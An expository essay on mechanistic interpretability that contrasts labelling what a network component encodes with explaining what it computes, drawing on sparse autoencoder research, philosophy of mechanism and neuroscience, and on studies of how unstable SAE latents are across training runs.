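# Description versus explanation in mechanistic interpretability: naming what a component encodes and specifying what it computes

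## What a component encodes and what it computes

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Developers choose the data and the training procedure, and the procedure sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large language model has billions of weights, and a person who reads through them learns almost nothing about what the network does. Researchers therefore divide the network into components, which can be any parts small enough to study, and try to work out what each one contributes. They can often say what a component responds to, but much less often how the network makes it respond or what the rest of the network does with the result.

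In a well-known case, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) broke down the internal states of a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild such states from a few active units out of a large dictionary. Each unit, called a latent, has a decoder direction, the fixed vector that it adds to the reconstruction. One of the millions of latents was labeled "Golden Gate Bridge". Anthropic reported that latents of this kind respond to a thing's name in many languages and to pictures of it. Turning up the bridge latent made the model mention the bridge in unrelated answers.

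The label roughly describes what this latent responds to, but it may be less accurate than it looks. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the label is based on the inputs that activate the latent most, and that most of the time when the latent is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Better labelling could fix this inaccuracy.

To explain how the model produces and uses this vector, we would need to know which earlier layers combine which words or image patches into it, and what later layers compute from it. A better label would not provide this information, and neither would the vector's exact values.

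Anthropic calls the latents themselves features, but it helps to distinguish the two. A latent is a unit of the tool, while a feature is a property the model represents, and a latent may not match any feature.

### Inside a transformer

Claude 3 Sonnet is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The values the network computes during a run are its activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

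Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer $\ell$ as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The vector $h$ is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its output to it, so at any depth $h$ equals the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

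Attention layers move information between tokens. Each consists of several heads. A head works out how much weight the current position should give to each position it can see, and adds a weighted mix of what it reads there to the current position's stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Each row of the matrix $W_1$ is a pattern, and one neuron measures how well the stream matches it. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ then acts on each neuron separately. ReLU, the simplest common choice, leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Each column of $W_2$ is the vector that one neuron writes back into the stream.

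Because of the nonlinearity, the effect of adding a given vector to the stream depends on what else the stream holds. Without it, the two matrices would reduce to a single matrix, and adding the vector would always change the MLP's output by the same amount. Suppose $a$ is 1 if the token "Golden" is present and 0 if not, and $b$ does the same for "Gate". A neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ gives 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise, so adding "Gate" changes its output only if "Golden" is already there.

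Researchers often look for features as directions in the space of activations. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept has a fixed direction $\phi$, that the projection $\phi^\top h$ measures roughly how strongly the concept is present, and that adding or subtracting $\phi$ shifts the model's behaviour accordingly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reports that the strong version, on which every concept works this way, is false for some models. The weaker claim, that some concepts work this way, has decent support, including the success of SAEs. Even then, a direction may capture only part of how a model represents a concept. For example, Barez and colleagues note that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request need not capture everything in the model that represents refusal.

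### Description and explanation

A description identifies what a component encodes or correlates with, as in "This latent is active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge." An explanation gives the steps by which the model produces or uses what the component encodes, precisely enough to predict outputs. An explanation of the bridge latent would include which heads bring "Golden" and "Gate" together, which neurons respond to the pair, what those neurons write, and what later layers compute from it. With that information, someone could calculate the latent's value on a sentence nobody had run through the model.

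Other definitions are similarly demanding. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding by what it lets a person do, such as predict the network's behaviour on arbitrary inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, requires internal variables and causal pathways that yield predictions on new examples and that interventions can test, always relative to a particular behaviour and distribution of examples. Everyday usage is looser, and many papers call a label an explanation.

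A description can be precise and still explain nothing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes this point about a recent Anthropic method. One adapted copy of a model turns an activation into a few fragments of English, and a second copy turns the English back into a vector. Training rewards the pair for producing a vector close to the original. On three Claude models, the reconstructions capture about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. But a close reconstruction shows only that the text holds enough information to pick out the activation. The text could still be wrong about what the activation does in the model. Similarly, a decoder direction picks out its latent exactly but doesn't, by itself, explain what later layers do with it.

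### Four steps from presence to algorithm

Between a bare description and a full explanation lie claims of intermediate strength. For the bridge latent they run as follows:

1. **The information is present.** An observer can tell from the activations whether the text concerns the bridge.
2. **The model uses it.** Changing the latent changes what the model does.
3. **The component has a stated role.** The observer can name the operation it performs, including what goes in and what comes out.
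4. **The roles combine into an algorithm.** The operations and the connections between them are enough to calculate the output from the input.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate the same claims, drawing on neuroscientists' decades of experience with the same problem. They add that the choice of component is itself a hypothesis, and that a study may take up these questions in any order. The steps therefore rank claims by strength, not by the order in which to investigate them. Researchers can easily move from one claim to the next without noticing.

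A model's activations often contain information that the model does not use. Hu and colleagues note that language models encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require. The accuracy with which a classifier reads a property off the activations does not necessarily reflect how much that property matters to behaviour. Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, use a toy model to show why. The model computes a function of two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and treats them as unrelated, but every pair $(x, y)$ in the data happens to fall on one complicated curve. Because the activations are transformations of the inputs, the curve shows up in them too, and a researcher might take it for a discovery about the model even though none of the model's computations depend on it.

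Showing that a model uses what a component encodes requires an intervention. Šekrst and Geld use an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues as their benchmark. Lindsey's team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a component labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When the team suppressed that component and put a "California" component in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the component is causally relevant, meaning that changing it changes the model's behaviour, and the specific change in the answer also supports the label. The experiment doesn't show how the model gets from Dallas to Texas, or what operation turns Texas and a request for a capital into Austin. That operation might be a single lookup in one MLP or the joint work of many heads and layers.

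A component's causal role is the particular operation it performs, and its relevance to a behavior can be a poor guide to that role. Hu and colleagues cite work on zebra finches in which briefly silencing one song region of the brain disrupts singing at once, which makes the region look indispensable. But birds with permanent damage to the region lose their song only temporarily. The sudden silencing had disturbed circuits downstream, and that disturbance caused part of the effect on singing.

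Even when we know each component's role, we may not know how the components are organised. While a mouse waits to make a prepared movement, neurons in the motor cortex of both hemispheres carry activity that predicts the movement. Each side might maintain this activity alone, both might maintain it redundantly, or each might depend on the other. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers silenced one side, and its activity recovered quickly once the silencing stopped. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. So either side can maintain the activity, and an intact side can restore the other. Studying only one hemisphere would not have revealed this, however well the researchers had characterised its neurons.

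A description can be correct even if it only names what a component encodes. An explanation also has to specify the component's role in the computation, and an account that goes no further than that is still partial.

### Taking a network apart

Sharkey and colleagues treat much of the field as reverse engineering in three stages. Decomposition breaks the network into simpler parts. Description, in their sense, proposes what each part does and how the parts interact. Validation tests whether those proposals make good predictions, and if they don't, the researcher revises the proposals or the decomposition. A component's role includes both what causes it to activate and what effects its activation has, and they prefer an account that gives both. A label based on the inputs that activate a component most strongly addresses only the causes, and the evidence it offers for them is only correlational.

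Tests of a hypothesis about a component vary in strength. One test is whether a label predicts a latent's activity on new text. A stronger test is to predict how removing the latent affects other components. In a still stronger test, Cammarata and colleagues replaced the curve-detecting parts of an image network with handcrafted substitutes based on their own account of how those parts worked. Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers have often skipped validation and presented hypotheses as conclusions. But a project can also validate its hypothesis and still end with a description, if it set out to predict only when a latent fires.

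They raise a deeper worry about dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs. The mechanisms a network has learned are in its weights, together with its nonlinearities and the rest of its architecture. Activations are the inputs and outputs of these mechanisms, so decomposing activations into a dictionary of directions does not decompose the mechanisms. Getting from latents to mechanisms takes further analysis, which can be laborious, compute-intensive, or dependent on the dataset.

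The "Golden" and "Gate" neuron shows what a description can leave out. Suppose one layer writes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ along some direction in the residual stream, and a layer in another model uses two neurons to write $\mathrm{ReLU}(a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ along the same direction.

| $a$ | $b$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
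| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

When each token is either fully present or absent, the two layers write identical values. An SAE trained on that output could not distinguish them, and the same label would fit the latent in both models. But the layers compute different functions, and their outputs differ when both inputs are at half strength. This difference is visible directly in their weights.

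Looking at the neurons inside the layer would distinguish these two cases, but it does not solve the general problem. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine an MLP that approximates $x^2$ with ten ReLU neurons. The ten activations span a ten-dimensional space, but the network uses only one direction in it, the one given by the output weights. The other nine are by-products of the approximation. The activations alone don't show which direction the network uses, so a method that uses only activations will probably return a set of directions that does not include it. A researcher can read the direction off the output weights when the layer computes one function, but not when 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions in overlapping groups. Chughtai and Bushnaq call what activation-only methods find "features of the activations", as opposed to "features of the model".

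In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note from June 2022, Olah compares a network's parameters to a compiled computer program and its activations to the program's memory. In this analogy, an SAE analyses the memory rather than the instructions. Yet Olah concludes that finding meaningful variables in memory is arguably the central task, because each parameter describes how earlier activations affect later ones and can't be interpreted without knowing what both sets of activations represent. He also grants that a variable ultimately gets its meaning from the operations that use it.

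Some readers of Chughtai and Bushnaq's post made a similar defence. They argued that if an SAE finds "red square" where the model has separate features for "red" and "square", people have still learned which concepts the model represents. The reply was that raw neurons would pass the same test, since they capture the activations without error, and that the whole purpose of a decomposition is to work out which pieces the model's computations use. Chughtai and Bushnaq do not regard their case as conclusive, hence the "may" in the title. It seems much stronger against explanations than against descriptions. The wrong split matters little to someone who wants to know whether a model represents red squares, but someone trying to write down the steps of the computation has to trace connections between pieces that the model does not use, and those connections can look far more complicated than the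 computation is.

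## What a mechanistic explanation must contain

In biology, explaining something usually means describing the mechanism that produces it. Philosophers of science have worked out in some detail what such a description must include, and most of their requirements carry over to neural networks. A description can be correct and still leave out much of what they require, as with "this latent encodes deception", a typical sentence in interpretability work.

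### Entities, activities and organisation

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are the parts, activities are what the parts do, and organisation is how the parts and their activities fit together in space and time. One example is the sodium channel, a protein in the membrane of a nerve cell. A spreading electrical change repels the positive charges on a helix in the protein, so the helix rotates and opens a pore. Hairpin-shaped parts of the protein then bend into the pore, and their charges make it selective for sodium ions, which flow in and change the cell's voltage. Each step produces the next. In a diagram of a mechanism such as A → B → C, each arrow has to stand for an activity, and the explanation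 has a gap wherever that activity is unknown.

The claim "this latent encodes deception" contains one entity and one verb but no organisation. It leaves out what determines the latent's value and what the model does as a result. Even the entity is doubtful, since the latent may not match any feature of the model.

It is also unclear which phenomenon the mechanism would explain. Craver argues in *When mechanistic models explain* that an explanation must start from a full characterisation of the phenomenon, including what sets it off, what prevents it and how it varies with background conditions. Deception is hard to characterise this fully. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that philosophers usually define deceiving as intentionally causing someone to believe something false, and lying as asserting something one doesn't believe.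 A feint in football deceives without asserting anything, and novelists write falsehoods without lying. One latent might be active on stories about con artists, another on false statements of any kind, and a third when the model itself is misleading a user. All three could be labelled "deception" even though they would belong to different mechanisms.

Machamer and colleagues observe that explanations in every field stop at parts the field considers unproblematic. Molecular biologists in 1999 stopped at molecules and ions, and rarely had a reason to continue to quantum mechanics. Neural networks have an unusually clear lowest level, because everything they do is arithmetic that researchers can inspect exactly. Researchers mainly lack intermediate parts, larger than a single weight, whose activities they can state.

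### Sketches and filler terms

Craver calls a description of a mechanism that has gaps a mechanism sketch. Gaps do little harm if the author marks them with an empty box or a question mark, but they are more dangerous when hidden by a verb such as "encode", "process" or "represent". Craver calls these verbs filler terms. The same word can be a filler term in one field and not in another. When a geneticist writes that a stretch of DNA codes for a protein, biologists can explain in detail how it does so. People have "only an illusion of understanding" when nobody can give such an explanation and they forget that the word stands for an unknown process.

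By this test, "encodes" in the sentence about deception is a filler term unless its author can replace it with something more specific. One improvement would be "these heads copy information about the speaker's goals to the current token, and these neurons respond when the goals conflict with the speaker's words", but "copy information about" would also need replacing.

Machamer and colleagues take an example from the history of research on protein synthesis. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram that showed where the energy came from, how amino acids became activated and where in the cell they joined into proteins. It had no step that put the amino acids in the right order. James Watson added one in his diagram of 1954. He proposed that RNA had a row of holes, each shaped by the surrounding bases to fit a particular amino acid. This was plausible and consistent with the evidence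 of the time, but it was wrong. Biologists soon found that the RNA in ribosomes, which was most of the RNA in a cell, had very similar base sequences in species with very different DNA, so it was unlikely to have enough differently shaped holes to order the amino acids of so many different proteins.

Watson had what Craver calls a how-possibly model, a set of parts and activities that would produce the phenomenon if they existed. A how-actually model describes the parts and activities that do produce it. How-possibly models of latents are easy to invent. For example, the deception latent might accumulate evidence that a speaker is insincere, and later layers might use it to predict the speaker's next words. This account includes entities, activities and an order, but there is so far no evidence that any model works this way.

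A model can also be precise and predictive without explaining much. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published an equation for the electric current across the membrane of a squid's nerve fibre:

$$I = C_M\frac{dV}{dt} + G_K n^4 (V - V_K) + G_{Na} m^3 h (V - V_{Na}) + G_l (V - V_l)$$

Here $V$ is how far the voltage is from its resting value. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, and the others are the potassium, sodium and leakage currents. Each $G$ is a maximum conductance, and $n$, $m$ and $h$ change with voltage and time to set how much of that conductance is available. Hodgkin and Huxley could derive the shape, threshold and speed of a nerve impulse from this equation. One can read $m^3h$ as the probability that three activating particles are in place and no blocking particle is. But they insisted that their success was no evidence for this mechanism, because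 equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the membrane's behaviour equally well. The equation doesn't show how the membrane changes its permeability, which biologists learned only when they worked out the structure of ion channels. Craver concludes that the equation alone does not explain the impulse, though he grants that it helped explain it when combined with what physiologists already knew about membranes and ions.

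SAEs can reconstruct activations closely, but Williams and colleagues note that the number and coarseness of the latents depend on the settings researchers choose. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the latents are parts of the model's mechanism.

Craver gives a practical reason for wanting more than a model that predicts well, which is that someone who knows the mechanism can also say what would happen if conditions changed. He cites Daniel Povinelli's experiments in which chimpanzees used a stick to get a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor. Three of the seven animals learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the peanut. Povinelli then turned the tube over so that the trap was on top and could catch nothing, but these three kept inserting the stick at the far end. If Povinelli is right, they had learned a rule that worked without learning why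 it worked.

### Marr's three levels

In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels for understanding a system that processes information. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies these levels to neural networks. The table compares the sentence about deception with each level.

| Level | Question | What "this latent encodes deception" contributes |
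|---|---|---|
| Computational | What is the goal of the computation, and why is it appropriate? | Nothing. The model might track deception to continue a story, to assess a user's claims or to mislead someone. |
| Algorithmic | What are the representations, and what steps transform them? | Possibly one representation, but no steps. |
| Implementation | How does the physical system carry out the algorithm? | Nothing, though the weights and code already answer this. |

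Neuroscientists have to work hard for facts about implementation, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that for a neural network we already know essentially everything there is to know formally at that level. They want explanations at the other two levels to be "runnable", meaning detailed enough for someone to turn into a working program. The sentence about deception isn't runnable, because it gives no procedure for computing the latent's value or for using it.

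### Neurons that "encode" things

Neuroscientists have argued about the word "encode" for much longer than interpretability researchers have, and Hu and colleagues trace part of this history. Around 1970, some neuroscientists proposed that cells responding selectively to faces or other objects explained how the brain represents objects. Later work on population coding shifted attention from single cells to the information that many cells carry together. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers could still decode task variables after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for them, so the information was not confined to these easily noticed neurons.

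Researchers can decode the category of an object a person is looking at from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. Experiments that damaged, silenced or stimulated face-selective regions showed that these regions contribute to perceiving faces, but did not show what they compute. Neuroscientists made progress by breaking the question of how the brain recognises objects into narrower ones, such as how populations of cells organise the relevant information, how later stages transform it and how it comes to guide behaviour. Hu and colleagues argue that research on image networks then went through much the same history. Researchers found units that detect particular objects, and later learned that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance for the task, although changing some interpretable units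 does affect the network's behaviour.

Brette (2018), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, goes further and argues that coding cannot be a valid basis for theories of brain function. First, the relation between a neuron's firing rate and the stimulus property it "encodes" depends on details of the experiment that are not in the firing rate. Second, a code is informative only to someone who already knows what its symbols refer to, but an animal has to build up its knowledge from relations between what it senses and what it does. Third, the brain is a dynamic system full of loops, and the coding metaphor treats it as a one-way chain from stimulus to response.

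The journal published 27 commentaries, which Brette answered in *Neural coding* (2019). One exchange was about whether the heart's spiking cells encode running speed. They fire faster when an animal runs faster, so by a loose definition they do, though hardly anyone would want to say so. Schultz and Gava, who defend neural coding as the study of the rules neurons obey, replied that this would not be a reasonable coding analysis because it doesn't identify the appropriate variables. Brette answered that they had not said what makes an analysis reasonable, which was the point in dispute. De Wit and colleagues agreed that what an experimenter can decode matters less than what the brain can decode. Brette objected that the brain does not literally decode anything, since it never turns its activity back into properties of the stimulus.

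Others defended coding as a scientific tool. Garson argued that the coding metaphor allowed Edgar Adrian, in the early twentieth century, to ask how patterns of stimulation relate to patterns of firing. Brette replied that meteorologists study how air pressure relates to rain without supposing that one encodes the other. Barack and Jaegle argued that Brette had mischaracterised the causal claims in coding analyses, and that breaking a system down in this way is coherent and essential for building models of the brain. Brette thinks that claims such as "this neuron's firing causes that behaviour" are inadequate even for a set of gears, where the explanation lies in how the parts work together. Much of both positions seems compatible, since finding out what individual neurons respond to may be necessary for building a model of the brain without being such a model. Brette also allows that the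 communication metaphor suits some cases, such as the conversion of light into a biological signal.

His argument about loops has less force against a transformer, whose layers form a one-way chain during a single pass, though each token the model generates becomes part of its next input. The other two arguments apply better. A latent's correlation with deception holds on the texts used to measure it, and the activation value does not indicate which texts those were. No part of the network knows what "deception" means, either. An explanation would have to replace "later layers read the latent as deception" with an account of what those layers compute from it.

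### Standards written for neural networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a definition for this setting. An explanation belongs to mechanistic interpretability if it is:

- **model-level**, so that it concerns the network itself, leaving aside the software, prompting and tools around it;
- **ontic**, so that it refers to real entities in the model;
- **causal-mechanistic**, so that it goes step by step from cause to effect without unexplained gaps;
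- **falsifiable**, so that it makes predictions that could fail.

The claim "This latent encodes deception" is about the model, and one can test it on new text. Whether the claim is ontic depends on whether the latent matches anything in the model. It is clearly not causal-mechanistic, and even a strong statistical association between the latent and deceptive text would not make it so.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness means that the explanation and the model produce the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness, or mechanistic faithfulness, means that the explanation also follows the model's own steps. Formally, an explanation that implies values $s_i$ at layer $i$ is faithful over a set of inputs to the extent that these values match the model's activations $x_i$. This test is much stricter than matching outputs, but it may still be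 too weak, because on inputs where each word is either fully present or absent, the formula for one of the two "Golden Gate" layers compared earlier would count as faithful to the other.

*Evaluating Explanations*, a companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), rates several methods by how well they address the causal-mechanistic requirement. SAEs get a middling grade, and circuit analysis, which looks for connected components that perform a task together, gets a good one. These grades are the authors' judgements of the methods, so they don't settle whether any particular circuit is right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also ask whether cataloguing a model's features is much different from naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact.

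Hu and colleagues focus more on what researchers can infer from each result while developing an explanation than on what the finished explanation contains. For example, to move from showing that a component is causally relevant to identifying its causal role, they advise researchers to state the operation they think the component performs, then predict where and when an intervention should have an effect, which downstream quantities should change, and which should stay the same.

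Suppose that removing the deception latent makes a model's fictional villains more honest. The latent might mark a character as a liar, or it might directly make false statements more likely. Either would explain the change, but if the latent marks characters, removing it should also change how other characters respond to the villain, even when those characters are telling the truth. The experiment would need care because later components can partly compensate for a removed one. Hu and colleagues note that this happens when researchers remove attention heads, and that the amount of compensation varies by input.

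Every result depends partly on how researchers measured it. Researchers should also check whether they started with the right unit, by looking for what stays constant when conditions change. For example, SAEs trained separately on the same kind of activations can disagree about individual latents but agree on the subspaces that groups of latents span. The claim "this latent encodes deception" might then be true of one SAE and have no counterpart in the next, so a claim about the subspace would be safer. Similarly, different components can carry out a similar algorithm as training proceeds, so the algorithm may be a more stable thing to explain than the components that implement it.

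### Explaining behaviour by what a model represents

A statement about what a model represents can arguably already be an explanation. Williams and colleagues call explanations in terms of features representational, meaning that they account for a system's behaviour by citing internal states whose function is to carry information about something else. Such a state is the vehicle, and what it is about is its content. Vehicles cause the behaviour, but content helps us make sense of it. In the Dallas experiment, the model answered "Sacramento" because it now represented the state as California, which would have been harder to see in a list of matrix multiplications.

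Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when activations that correlate with a property also represent it. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. For the deception latent, the third condition requires that a researcher could activate it while the model reads an honest text and predictably make the model treat the text as deceptive. If the latent met all three conditions, "encodes deception" would be a substantive claim that explains some of the model's behaviour, but the researcher might still not know any of the steps by which the model detects deception.

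Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one true decomposition, because mechanisms contain other mechanisms. A neuron's firing is a simple activity in an account of a brain circuit, but it also has its own mechanism, which involves ion channels. Neither level is more real than the other. A researcher could therefore treat "detects deception" as a basic activity and use it to explain the model's behaviour, much as biologists stop at molecules. This seems right as a point about levels, but chemists can answer many further questions about molecules, while nobody can yet answer the corresponding questions about most latents.

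How much detail is enough also depends on the question. Craver argues that an ideally complete description of a mechanism would include too much for people to use or learn from. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly hold that a crude intervention requires less precision than guarantees about a model's behaviour. But Craver adds that once the question is fixed, which facts are relevant is an objective matter. Someone who asks why a model called a con man's promise worthless may need to know only that it represented the promise as deceptive. If the question is how the model itself comes to mislead a user, the answer depends on what activates the latent and what later layers do with its activity, even if the person asking would have accepted the label.

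## How a feature direction is found and what it leaves open

The Golden Gate Bridge latent and many of the other directions that researchers have labelled came from SAEs. An SAE gives each direction as an exact list of numbers, but whether we can treat the direction as a known part of the model depends on how the SAE arrives at those numbers.

### From activations to a dictionary

A researcher picks one site in the model, such as the residual stream after a middle layer, runs the model on a large body of text, and records the activation vector $h$ at each token. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, worked mainly at layer 7 of GPT-2, an early and fairly small language model, where $h$ has 768 entries. The SAE encodes each $h$ as a much longer vector $z$, with one entry per latent (16,384 in their case), and then rebuilds $h$ from it:

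$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b), \qquad \hat h = Dz + b'$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a pattern, and the encoder measures how well $h$ matches it. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ sets most of the results to zero. The columns of $D$ are the decoder directions. Training adjusts both matrices and both bias vectors to make the following quantity small on average:

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

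The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' activations, weighted by $\lambda$, and it pushes most of them to zero. Designers hold each column of $D$ to length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking $z$ and scaling up $D$ without changing the reconstruction. Many recent SAEs instead use TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $z$. Gerasimov and colleagues set $k$ to 64, so at most 64 of the 16,384 latents are active at any token.

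The reconstruction is a sum, $\hat h = b' + z_1d_1 + z_2d_2 + \dots$, where $d_j$ is column $j$ of $D$. The column determines only that $\hat h$ changes by exactly $d_j$ when latent $j$'s activation rises by 1 and the others stay the same.

The encoder determines when the latent is active, and it is part of the SAE. Nothing in GPT-2 computes $W_{\text{enc}}h + b$. The next layer applies its own weights to $h$, whether or not anyone has trained an SAE. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with a search for a better $z$ at each token, which improved the reconstruction. Replacing the encoder can change which latents count as active without changing anything in the model.

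### Three models with one dictionary

Suppose $h$ has only two entries, and the text produces only the values (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). An SAE with two latents can reconstruct all four exactly, using the decoder directions (1,0) and (0,1). Suppose also that the labels are perfect, meaning the first latent is active exactly when a sentence is a question, and the second exactly when it is in French. Three models could share all of this and differ only in what they compute next.

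| $h_1$ (question) | $h_2$ (French) | Model A: $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-1)$ | Model B: $h_1+h_2-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-1)$ | Model C: $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Model A computes AND, so it picks out French questions. Model B computes XOR, so it picks out sentences that are French or questions but not both. Model C does not use the first direction. SAE training uses only $h$, so with the same data and starting weights it returns the same dictionary for all three models. But if we remove the first direction from a French question, the output falls from 1 to 0 in model A, rises from 0 to 1 in model B and doesn't change in model C. We can therefore know the directions exactly without knowing how a model uses them, or whether it does.

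The label also leaves open how the network computes the feature from its input, as it did for the two "Golden Gate" layers. Suppose a model reads whole numbers from 1 to 99, and one entry of $h$ is 1 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones. One network might compute this value by checking the last digit, while another might have memorised the 49 even numbers in the range. Their activations are identical for every number in this range, and "even number" is the right label for both. Given 128, the first network would output 1 and the second would output 0.

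More text would reveal the list if it included larger numbers. It would not distinguish models A, B and C as long as $h$ took only those four values, because the models differ in weights that act after $h$. Real activations may contain indirect hints about those weights, since training shapes each layer to suit the layers after it, but the SAE's objective does not include those layers.

### Training the same SAE twice

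In this example the SAE found the right directions. With real activations nobody knows the right answer in advance, but one can at least train the SAE twice and check whether the results agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same activations, in the same order, from Pythia 160M, a small open model. Only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, differed. They then paired each latent with one in the other SAE to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both led to the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

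Only 42% of the 32,768 latents were shared, and for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, only 30% were. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs of Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated names of places and institutions in legal citations, and its label predicted its activity well, but the latent matched to it in the other SAE responded to punctuation. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up activation space in a useful way, which is a weaker claim than saying that it lists the features the model uses.

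Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that about 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's because the model, site and dictionary size differ, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents, which levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

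An SAE can reconstruct activations well before its latents have settled. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs of Gemma 2 2B trained on various amounts of text with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was only modestly worse, but just 2% of the latents had a close match in the reference SAE. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the dictionaries being compared must converge as data grows, provided that several conditions hold. One is that every dictionary that minimises the training objective contains the same directions, which more data cannot ensure.

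Sparse dictionary learning can fail to find a model's feature directions even if the model's activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) show that when there are more latents than features, many dictionaries reconstruct the activations about equally well, and some contain none of the true directions. They produced such a case with four known directions and a reconstruction error close to zero. Their remedy is to tie some latents to known directions, so it helps only when some directions are already known.

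Classical theory guarantees that the true directions can be recovered when they are close to perpendicular, but Barez and colleagues think they probably aren't in large language models. They describe a newer approach that fine-tunes the model together with its SAE to make the decoder directions perpendicular. This makes the features easier to recover, but they are features of the fine-tuned model, not the original.

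### Stable subspaces and unstable latents

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents' decoder directions concentrated in a lower-dimensional part of activation space, which was much the same from one seed to the next. The SAEs differed in which axes they used within it. To see whether this could happen with known features, the team built artificial data from 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrestricted directions, and the other twenty lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the eighty almost perfectly. The latents for the twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although different runs still found similar subspaces.

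Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent in a language model arises this way. They found that individual unstable latents matter little. These latents tended to respond to rare surface patterns such as word fragments, and removing a random sample of them harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable latents.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, seem to find the opposite. They ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed each one. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, a much higher share than among latents chosen at random. The cause was a few entries of $h$ that take enormous values at certain tokens. As a result, a single direction accounts for 97% of the variance in GPT-2's activations.

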